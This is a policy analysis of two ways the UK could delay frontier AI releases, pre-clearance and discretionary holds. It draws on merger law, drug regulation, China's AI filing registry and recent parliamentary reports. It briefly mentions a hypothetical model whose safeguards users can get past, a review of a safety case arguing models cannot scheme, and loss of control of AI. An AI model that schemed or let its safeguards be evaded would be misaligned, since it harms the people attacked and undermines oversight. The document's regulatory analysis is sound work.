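# Pre-clearance or discretionary holds: two ways for the UK to delay a frontier AI release

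## What the two powers are and where UK law stands

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and each decides for itself when to release a new one in the UK. Parliament could give a regulator one of two powers to delay a release. Under pre-clearance, a model that meets the regime's legal test (a "covered model") may not launch until the regulator has cleared it. Lawyers call such a rule suspensive. Under a discretionary hold, developers may launch a model when they like unless the regulator orders them to delay it. As of early December 2026, no UK body has either power over frontier models.

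### Four questions that separate the designs

The two powers differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under pre-clearance, the model stays off the market, whereas if the regulator only has a discretionary power to impose a hold, the model launches on the planned date. So an understaffed or distracted regulator causes unwanted delays under pre-clearance, but lets models launch unexamined under a system of discretionary holds.

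Legislators worried about slow regulators often add deemed clearance, meaning permission that arises automatically when the regulator misses its deadline. This blurs the distinction between the two powers, because a developer can then eventually release its model without a response from the regulator, as it can under a discretionary hold. Pre-clearance starts to work like a fixed waiting period during which the regulator can veto the release.

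The designs also differ in who must act first. Under pre-clearance, the developer must apply and has a strong incentive to submit a complete application early. Under a hold, the regulator must learn that a launch is coming, decide to examine it (a step known as call-in) and issue an order in time. A duty of notification, which obliges developers to tell the regulator about planned releases, makes this much easier. Parliament could create a hold without that duty, but the regulator would then rely on what companies chose to disclose.

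Either power can put the burden of proof on the developer or the regulator. Pre-clearance typically requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, while a hold typically requires the regulator to show grounds for stopping it. But EU merger law forbids companies to complete a large merger before clearance and still requires the European Commission to make the case for prohibiting the deal. A medicines company also has to wait for approval, but it must show that its product is safe and works. Parliament could likewise write a hold that requires the developer to show its model is safe enough once the regulator has called it in.

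Under either power, someone has to prove that a release meets or fails a standard, and the standard for frontier AI is in dispute. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

The two powers also differ in what counts as a breach. Under pre-clearance, a developer that launches without clearance breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless. A prosecutor needs little more than the dates of launch and any clearance, and proof that the rule covered the model. Under a discretionary hold, launching is lawful until an order is made. The developer breaks the law by defying the order, or by failing to notify where the law requires it.

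### One model, two routes

Suppose a developer wants to launch a model called Heron in the UK on 1 March. Heron has a flaw: a user who words a request in a particular way can get past its safeguards and obtain working attacks on hospital software. The developer has not noticed. (The dates and time limits below are imaginary.)

Under pre-clearance, the developer applies on 1 December and the regulator has 90 days to decide. In late January, the regulator's testers find the flaw. The regulator pauses the 90-day period for three weeks while the developer repairs the safeguard, then retests Heron and clears it on 15 March, so the launch is two weeks late. If the testers had missed the flaw, the dangerous version would have launched with the regulator's approval. If they had not finished testing in time, Heron would have waited, unless a deemed-clearance clause allowed it to launch once the extended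 deadline passed.

Under a hold with 30 days' notification, the developer of the same model files its notice on 30 January. The regulator has several such notices and must choose which models to call in. If it calls Heron in, the testers have four weeks to find the flaw, and the regulator must use their finding to write a reasoned order that meets the statutory test and reaches the developer before 1 March. If all that happens, the result resembles the first scenario, with a repair, a second test and a launch in mid-March.

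If the testers find the flaw on 5 March instead, Heron has already been released. A regulator with the right powers could still order the service to stop if the model runs on the developer's own servers. If Heron is an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download, other people already have copies that nobody can recall. If the regulator never picks Heron at all, the developer launches on time and breaks no rule about release.

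So the two designs can lead to the same decision about Heron on the same evidence, but their outcomes differ when the evidence comes late or nobody looks for it.

The term "standstill" can refer to either power, so "hold" is clearer for the discretionary one. In EU merger law, the "standstill obligation" automatically bans companies from completing a deal before clearance, which makes it a form of pre-clearance. In discussions of AI policy, a "standstill power" can mean an authority's ability to order a particular release to stop. Readers of a proposal for a "standstill" therefore need to check whether the wait begins automatically or only when an official orders it.

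### What British authorities can do now

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, is the nearest thing the UK has to an examiner of frontier models. It tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, states that AISI "is not a regulator". According to the committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A right of access would ensure that AISI could see models before release, but only some power over release would ensure that a disagreement about safety led to action.

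In *MPs on AI* (2024), Rowe reported that another Commons committee had found that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to access some developers' models for the pre-deployment testing that was meant to be a focus of its work. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, since refusal broke an agreement made at the international summit of November 2023.

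The government's more recent account is much more positive. On 20 May 2026, according to an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model. The word "engaged" leaves unclear how long the testers had, what they could examine, and whether any company changed a launch date because of what they found.

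Other regulators do not fill the gap. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some remit over AI. Three gave evidence at the parliamentary hearing it covers, held on 4 February 2026: Ofcom (communications and online safety), the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Their powers apply to particular uses of AI after deployment, and none of the three can refuse a new AI product or approve one in advance. They wanted a body to coordinate existing regulators rather than a single powerful AI regulator. The chair of the equality commission, whose budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, said lack of money was the greater obstacle.

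At the same hearing, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with pharmaceuticals, an industry that nobody would leave without a dedicated regulator. Her point was about having a specialist regulator, which could operate under either design. The comparison is therefore not an argument for pre-clearance, even though medicines need approval before sale.

Both powers also have a jurisdictional limit that drafting cannot remove. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British order could keep a hosted service from British customers, but it could not by itself stop the company from launching elsewhere. For open-weight models, this limit may matter more than the choice between the two designs.

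### From a promise to "potential interventions"

In its 2024 general election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. More than two years later, MPs were still asking for the bill.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer on 23 February 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, a hospital or bank that uses a model answers to its own sector's regulator. The approach doesn't cover the release of the model itself, although "vast majority" leaves room for an exception at the frontier. In evidence recorded by UK Parliament, Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human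 Rights that the government had prioritised building public-sector expertise, particularly through AISI, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was heading.

That second argument deserves some weight, because a statute that fixes today's tests and thresholds could be out of date within a year. But it is an argument about how to write the rule. Under either pre-clearance or a hold, Parliament could leave the tests to a regulator that updates them.

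Some parliamentarians grew more impatient for AI legislation over the summer. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer called for an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and for a cross-sector bill based on principles and outcomes. Soon afterwards, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill came before Parliament, the latest of several private members' bills on AI. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

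A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July and gave Narayan the right to attend Cabinet. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He said ministers were examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond. This rules out neither design and commits the government to nothing, but it is more open than the February answer.

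### Two committees, two different bills

Nine days before that letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members each from the Commons and the Lords, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, and gave the government two months to respond. It is mostly concerned with how organisations use AI, such as profiling of prisoners, disciplinary flags against workers, facial recognition in public places and sexualised deepfakes. It wants Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the rest according to risk.

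ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee found regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of a system that poses unacceptable risks. The remedies ITPro describes include a single statutory oversight body with codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions, and a duty of due diligence along the whole supply chain. A developer could be subject to all of these and still choose its own launch date. The report is therefore good evidence that current law contains no power over releases, but much weaker support for either of the two designs.

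The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then heard from AISI and senior officials. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards.

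SCL, an association for technology law, gives the fullest account of the committee's recommendations. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce. The regulator could make developers submit their safety claims for outside checking, interrupt high-risk training runs and tests, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a running service if its risks cannot be controlled.

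It is unclear from the committee's summary and SCL's account whether a release would have to wait for clearance or would have to wait only if the regulator issued an order, and the recommendations support both readings. One of the ten gaps, in SCL's wording, is the absence of "mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments" before deployment of high-risk systems. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The developer would therefore have to act first and carry at least part of the burden of proof, as is normally the case under pre-clearance.

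But a law could require a developer to complete an assessment, and let an outsider scrutinise it, without making the launch depend on the regulator's approval. The committee also treats the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, and it asks for a power to "delay" a launch. A regulator under full pre-clearance would have little need for that power, since the launch would already be waiting for approval. The wording therefore fits compulsory assessment combined with a discretionary hold somewhat better than it fits pre-clearance, although "prohibit" could also describe a refusal of clearance. The committee also lists safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap, which leaves room for a stricter rule for open-weight models than for other models.

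### The Prime Minister's four guardrails

On 30 November, twelve days after the report, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs and read from a letter setting out AISI's concerns. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute believes, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

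Burnham asked for international agreement on four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

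Independent checking would need access to models, which AISI now has only with the companies' consent. "Step in" could mean ordering a company to delay a release, but it could just as well mean an engineer switching off a faulty system. None of the four, as Downing Street words them, gives anyone authority over a launch date. The Prime Minister likewise only asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

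His main proposal is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign at a summit in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV notes that President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, which is a difficulty for a plan that depends on the US, where so many of the developers are based. The same report notes that Anthropic was voluntarily delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety.

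The Commons committee also wants international rules, and it asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months. But according to SCL, it insists that seeking international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards, which sets it apart from an approach that puts the compact first. Governments customarily answer select committee reports within two months, so ministers' formal reply on the proposed bill and regulator is due in January 2027.

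## The case for clearance before every covered release

Supporters of pre-clearance worry most about releases that nobody can undo, especially the publication of a model's parameters. A regulator can order a hosted model offline, but attackers may have weeks to use it before that happens. Nobody can be sure beforehand which release will be dangerous, so supporters want every covered model to wait until someone outside the company has examined it.

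### The comparison with medicines

Supporters often point to the way governments approve drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States, opens with a 1937 drug disaster. The American company S.E. Massengill developed a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and no laboratory tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

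A power to halt sales would have done little good before the first deaths, because the FDA had no reason to suspect the drug. A toxicity test would have revealed the poison, but no law required the company to run one. Under pre-clearance, a product stays off the market until the company has produced evidence that it is safe, whether or not the regulator suspects a problem.

The 1938 law also shows how a deadline can weaken such a rule. It gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

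The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined how far the comparison carries over to AI in *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It found that foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel and potentially just as dangerous. But it also noted that the FDA mostly judges a product in a narrow context. A frontier model has many more uses than a device such as a heart valve, and may write legal letters for one user and malicious code for another.

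Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and they can measure whether a drug works. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, found no consensus on what would count as efficacy for AI. A regulator for frontier models would therefore have to clear them on risk alone or find a new way to measure benefit. Slow approval also delays patients' access to useful drugs, and licensing AI would similarly delay access to useful models. So the comparison with medicines is a good argument for making companies test models before release, but it is little help in deciding what result is good enough.

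### Who has to produce the evidence

A developer knows far more about its model than any regulator, because it has the training records, the internal test results and the engineers who saw the model misbehave. Under a discretionary hold, it has little to gain from volunteering bad news, since the regulator cannot issue an order without grounds. Parliament could add a duty to hand over documents, but officials would still have to know what to ask for.

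Under pre-clearance, a gap in the evidence delays the developer's own launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that a power to stop development or sale significantly increases a developer's incentive to supply safety information. The AI Now Institute similarly attributes much of the FDA's power over drugs to its control over entry to the market. Pre-clearance would be a large change for the UK, where AISI has access to models only with the companies' consent.

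The Ada Lovelace Institute also argues that regulators learn from the approval process. The FDA built much of its expertise by making approval decisions, and a new AI regulator could do the same. It would see harmless models as well as alarming ones, which would give it some idea of what a normal test result looks like, a baseline it would lack if it examined only suspicious cases.

However, the developer would still choose much of the evidence, at least until the regulator had testers skilled enough to challenge it. The institute lists overreliance on industry as a weakness of the FDA's approach, and wants independent evaluators and mandatory industry fees to reduce it. Under pre-clearance, missing evidence would delay the company's release, but the regime cannot guarantee that the company reports its evidence honestly or that the right test exists.

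Supporters also claim that applying one rule to every company makes favouritism harder. If a minister can choose which models to hold, companies have a reason to lobby for theirs to be exempted. A requirement that every covered model wait means no company can lobby its way out of the initial review, and rivals that have been through the same procedure can more easily notice special treatment.

This is probably the weakest part of the case, because companies could lobby over the clearance rules instead. They would press for a narrower definition of a covered model, a faster review or gentler conditions. Large developers might even welcome a costly procedure that smaller rivals could not afford.

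### The EU's rule for mergers

EU merger control has made companies wait for clearance for decades, so it shows what such a rule looks like in a mature legal system. The current version is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the EU Merger Regulation. Its main turnover test, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, covers deals in which the companies together turn over more than €5 billion worldwide and at least two of them each turn over more than €250 million in the EU. The test exempts deals in which each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

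The companies must notify the European Commission of a covered deal before completing it. Article 7 forbids them to put the deal into effect until the Commission has cleared it. The ban applies automatically, without an order or any suspicion of harm. But a bidder may buy shares in a public takeover if it does not vote them, and the Commission can exempt companies from the ban in a particular case.

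The first phase of review lasts 25 working days from a complete notification, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to handle the case. Most deals end there with a clearance. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days. That becomes 105 if the companies offer concessions late in the process, and the parties can agree to up to 20 more. The two phases can therefore last 160 working days, a little over seven months, before counting any pauses for missing information. If the Commission misses its deadline, the regulation treats the deal as cleared. (American merger law works differently, with a fixed waiting period after which the companies may proceed unless the authorities act.)

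The Commission can also clear a deal on condition that, for example, the buyer sells a competing business. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer offer a hosted version of a model but not publish its parameters, or clear a launch only once the developer has repaired a safeguard.

Companies that complete a merger before the European Commission clears it risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In April 2018 the Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, even though it had cleared the deal subject to conditions. Altice had obtained vetoes over PT Portugal's ordinary business and had in some instances influenced its decisions before clearance, partly even before notifying the Commission of the deal. The EU courts later upheld the findings but trimmed the fine.

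Courts have nevertheless had to decide where preparing a deal ends and completing it begins. In *Ernst & Young*, another 2018 case, a Danish accountancy firm had given notice to leave its international network as soon as it agreed to merge. The Court of Justice held that this did not breach Article 7, because ending the old arrangement did not help to transfer control of the firm. An AI statute would lead to similar disputes over what counts as "release", because developers often give a model to selected customers, or use it heavily themselves, long before they announce a launch.

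The merger rule is good evidence that a legislature can write an automatic ban with deadlines, conditions and penalties, and that a regulator can enforce it against large companies. The argument from irreversibility is even stronger for AI than for mergers, because the Commission can order merged companies to separate, even if the process is messy, but nobody can get every copy of a published model deleted. The analogy is weaker for the decision itself. The Commission asks one legal question, whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition, and has decades of cases to guide it. It must also prove its case to prohibit a deal, whereas most supporters of AI licensing want the developer to prove safety.

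### What the AI proposals would require

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out an early version of the idea in 2023. It recommended that foundation models require approval before they reach the market, with third-party audits as part of the process. It also suggested a further approval stage for some high-risk applications, so a hospital tool built on an approved model might need its own approval.

Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described a licence for wide deployment that developers would obtain and keep by showing that they met specified safety standards. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. Models have since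 become far more capable, so that warning does not settle what to do now. The paper's two conditions for licensing are still a sensible test for any new proposal.

They also saw that requiring approval only at release might be too late. Someone could steal a model before launch, or the developer could use it internally without ever selling it. They therefore considered a second licence, for development, and compared it with the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft. The comparison is apt because a test flight can kill people before the manufacturer has sold the aircraft.

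*Certified Safe* sets out the full sequence for pre-clearance in the strict sense. A developer planning a training run above a computing threshold would need authorisation to train. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before permitting deployment on stated terms. The proposal names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the public supporters of approval regulation at the time.

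Two more recent texts resemble licensing but work differently in detail. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system unless its developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would have to hand over whatever the department needs, which could include code, training data and the model's parameters. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts publishing an open model as deployment. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

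But the bill sets no pass mark and provides for no decision to approve or refuse a release. A developer whose model performed alarmingly would receive a formal report on the risks but could still launch if it had cooperated. Release therefore depends on giving testers access, and the company still decides whether the model is safe enough. The bill also doesn't specify whether participation means waiting for the tests to finish. It does require the department to send Congress a plan within 360 days, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The bill was still a proposal when AGORA's copy of the US Senate text was collected in February 2026. A later draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a title with closely matching headings.

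The British text is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from a non-profit organisation that campaigns against superintelligent AI. It would make AISI a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 operations, large data centres would need another to operate, and companies would need a third to build applications on a licensed model. Approval for the third would be automatic if the application added no significant capability. None of the three is a licence to release the model. However, the brief also provides that nobody should develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about the capabilities of concern. A regulator might control release through that rule, but the brief does not state the procedure.

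ControlAI's more recent proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is the private member's bill mentioned earlier, and it contains no licensing scheme. It would make developing or deploying superintelligence a crime, and would let the Home Secretary suspend activities or issue emergency directions when a model's dangerous skills approach a certain level. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had given 8 September as the expected date. For ordinary frontier models, then, the bill relies on case-by-case orders, which puts it closer to a discretionary hold than to pre-clearance.

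### China's filing system

China already requires developers to file public-facing AI models with regulators before launch, and has done so since 2023, according to Qian's *China’s AI Landscape*. Officially, the requirement covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, it generally doesn't cover internal research or tools that only a company's own employees use.

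The provider first assesses the service's security and applies through its local cyberspace office. The national Cyberspace Administration then completes the filing. An application that only calls a model already on file has a lighter process and registers with the local office. After launch, the application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the regulatory system back to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which already combined filing with a security assessment.

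The system handles many cases. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 completed filings at the end of 2025. The latest official count, published on 20 November, is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed filing, 133 of them in September and October, and 955 applications or functions had registered, 224 of them in the same two months.

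A British regulator would deal with far fewer models, so the Chinese numbers are some evidence that compulsory clearance need not halt an industry. But they don't show how many applicants gave up or how long the successful ones waited. Qian also describes the Chinese registry as designed to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability, which is a very different task from checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

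The registry also lists models by family, so new versions generally don't get their own entries. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although R1 was a substantially different reasoning model. If Britain copied this approach, it would examine the first Heron but might miss a much more capable successor.

### Clearance against what standard?

The main objection to pre-clearance is that a regulator cannot certify a model as safe enough when nobody agrees what that means. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this. It says the main difficulties for its own plan include writing requirements specific enough to test yet broad enough to guarantee readiness, and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted investment in standards and expertise before strict enforcement. Research after 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, covered in ITPro's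 *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found that evaluations alone cannot establish that a product built on a foundation model is safe.

China avoids part of the problem because its officials decide which answers are unacceptable. Guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 told providers to sample at least 1,000 test questions and reach a pass rate of at least 90%. A tester can read an answer and mark it, but would find it much harder to establish that no user, with any amount of effort, will get dangerous help from a model.

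This objection is a bigger problem for pre-clearance than for discretionary holds. Officials also need a standard to justify a hold, but only for the models they stop, and they can reserve holds for clear cases. Under pre-clearance, the regulator must justify every approval as well, including those for the many models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A cautious regulator might refuse harmless models because no one has proved them safe, while one under pressure might approve any model submitted with enough paperwork.

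The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with lighter approval requirements and strong transparency, then setting standard thresholds once regulators have agreed tests. That is practical, but early clearances would not establish much about safety. The public, and perhaps the developer's lawyers, might treat them as stronger evidence of safety than they are.

The safety case is a more developed reply. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer makes and defends a claim about its model, so the regulator does not need one test that fits every model. For Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, the developer might claim that it gives attackers no meaningful help against hospital software. Since Heron has the necessary skill, the argument would depend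 on its safeguards. Reviewers could ask how many ways of wording a request the developer had tried, and whether independent testers had tried others.

British regulators already have long experience of pre-clearance. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, new rules barred offshore oil and gas installations from operating until the regulator had accepted a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the wider point that licensing authorities routinely decide on high-stakes systems that do not yet exist. They rely on mature theory and on evidence from earlier systems and components, and they judge whether the case is reasonable given precedent.

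Frontier developers can supply the earlier systems and some of the component evidence, but they have no mature theory that predicts what a new model will be able to do, which limits the comparison with an oil platform. The same paper recommends decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. A regulator could follow that advice by clearing a model for a limited group first and asking for a revised safety case before a wider launch. This would not help with open-weight models, because publishing the parameters releases the model widely from the first day.

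Developers' practice is also uneven. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules require companies to give their reasons for deploying a model, and that safety cases may serve different purposes depending on their scope. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme (secretly pursue goals of their own). They could not tell whether the argument had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was meant as research. Pre-clearance would at least end that kind of uncertainty, because the developer could not launch until the regulator had accepted its case.

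Even a good safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. If a developer shows convincingly that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a serious attack, someone still has to decide whether to allow the launch. The Commons committee would have ministers decide how much risk society should tolerate. Until they do, a regulator could demand better arguments from developers but would struggle to explain why one model passed and another failed.

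## The case for a power to hold selected releases

Supporters of a discretionary hold argue that most releases add little risk. A developer might launch a cheaper version of last year's model, or the same model with a better voice. If the regulator had to clear every release, its testers would spend weeks confirming that updates like these add little risk. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and AI companies compete to hire them. Supporters would rather let routine launches go ahead so that these experts can spend more time on the few models that look worrying.

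### Choosing what to examine

Officials can't know beforehand which release will be dangerous, but they can make a reasonable guess. A model much better at hacking than anything its developer has offered before deserves a closer look than one that is slightly faster. So does an old model that the developer relaunches with weaker safeguards. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) uses much the same two tests to decide when a developer must publish a system card, a document describing a model's capabilities and risks.

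A regulator could sort notifications by how much each model differs from earlier ones. If Heron were a smaller version of a model that AISI had already tested, it could launch without further checks. If it were far better at hacking than its predecessor, the regulator could call it in for review. However, the developer usually measures the difference first, and a developer that underestimates Heron's capabilities will describe the release as routine.

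A hold also lets officials change what they look for as the science develops. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. He thinks a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He now wants binding rules because he thinks the risks have become clear.

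Amodei's preferred comparison is a poor fit for a hold, though, because it is an example of pre-clearance. He wants to model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. For AI, he proposes a government power to block a model if a third party's assessment shows unacceptable risks.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based UK regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator could run either regime. The paper's view that the UK lacks the US's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's power to shape markets is more useful to supporters of a hold. A developer might postpone its British launch rather than seek separate approval for every model, whereas a hold would require little of the developer unless the regulator acted.

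Supporters also expect the power to change how companies behave even if officials rarely use it. A developer that knows the regulator can stop a launch has a reason to show officials the model early and fix any problems they find. British merger control offers some of the best evidence for this.

### How Britain freezes mergers

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, companies generally don't have to tell the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a merger, and they can complete it without permission. The CMA can review a deal if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, or if the deal meets one of two other tests based partly on the companies' share of supply. It has a team that looks for mergers that companies haven't reported, and it can usually refer a merger for an in-depth inquiry until four months after the deal has closed and become public.

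If the companies have already merged, the CMA usually makes an initial enforcement order while it investigates. They must then stop integrating, run the two businesses separately and keep their commercial secrets from each other. To make the order, the CMA needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that the companies have merged or are planning to, not evidence of harm to competition. It can also forbid companies to complete a deal, but rarely does. The first review lasts up to 40 working days. If serious concerns remain, an in-depth inquiry can take another 24 weeks, or 32 with an extension.

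Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, in May 2020 without waiting for clearance. The following month, the CMA ordered Facebook to freeze the integration. In October 2021 it fined Facebook £50.5 million, mostly for deliberately failing to report on its compliance as the order required. The CMA eventually made Facebook sell Giphy, and Shutterstock bought it in 2023 for $53 million, far less than Facebook had paid.

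Few buyers want to take that risk. Companies whose deals raise serious competition questions therefore tend to notify the CMA first, and many agree not to complete until it has cleared the deal. Because the CMA can freeze a merger, companies tend to wait even when the law doesn't require them to.

Parliament has made one exception to voluntary notification. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, technology companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" must report certain deals worth at least £25 million and then wait five working days before completing them. In January 2026 the government consulted on clearer tests for which deals the CMA can review, and on replacing the independent panels that decide in-depth cases. It did not propose making notification compulsory for everyone.

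An AI regulator could usefully copy the CMA's low threshold for a temporary freeze. It could hold Heron on reasonable suspicion, then investigate before deciding whether to impose a longer hold. The CMA also makes the order itself, and companies can challenge it afterwards before a tribunal.

The timing of the CMA's merger reviews would be harder to copy, because merged companies can usually still be separated but a developer often cannot undo a release. An AI regulator would therefore need notice before a release, like the notice of mergers that the CMA now gets from designated technology companies.

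### Anthropic's four grounds for action

Anthropic's framework is one of the most detailed recent proposals for a selective power, and its rules would bind Anthropic itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the framework went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

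Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
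- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards. The harm must involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI, or automated research that could worsen the other three.

The agency could then seek fines for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to bar the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to a model already in use.

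Anthropic suggests three safeguards against overreach. The first is that the agency would have to sue for a remedy rather than impose one itself. If a catastrophe looked imminent, the law could allow either a fast-track hearing or a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would also have to apply the same standards to all models of equivalent capability, and could not favour or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. Developers could challenge its remedies through expedited judicial review.

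Anthropic offers the remedies and safeguards as options that legislators can combine, suggests that they could start with a lighter version, and encourages other countries to adapt a text written mainly for the US federal government. The choice of options would affect the agency's power. An agency that could block a launch itself and defend the decision afterwards would resemble the CMA, while one that first had to win a lawsuit using a private evaluator's findings would be much weaker.

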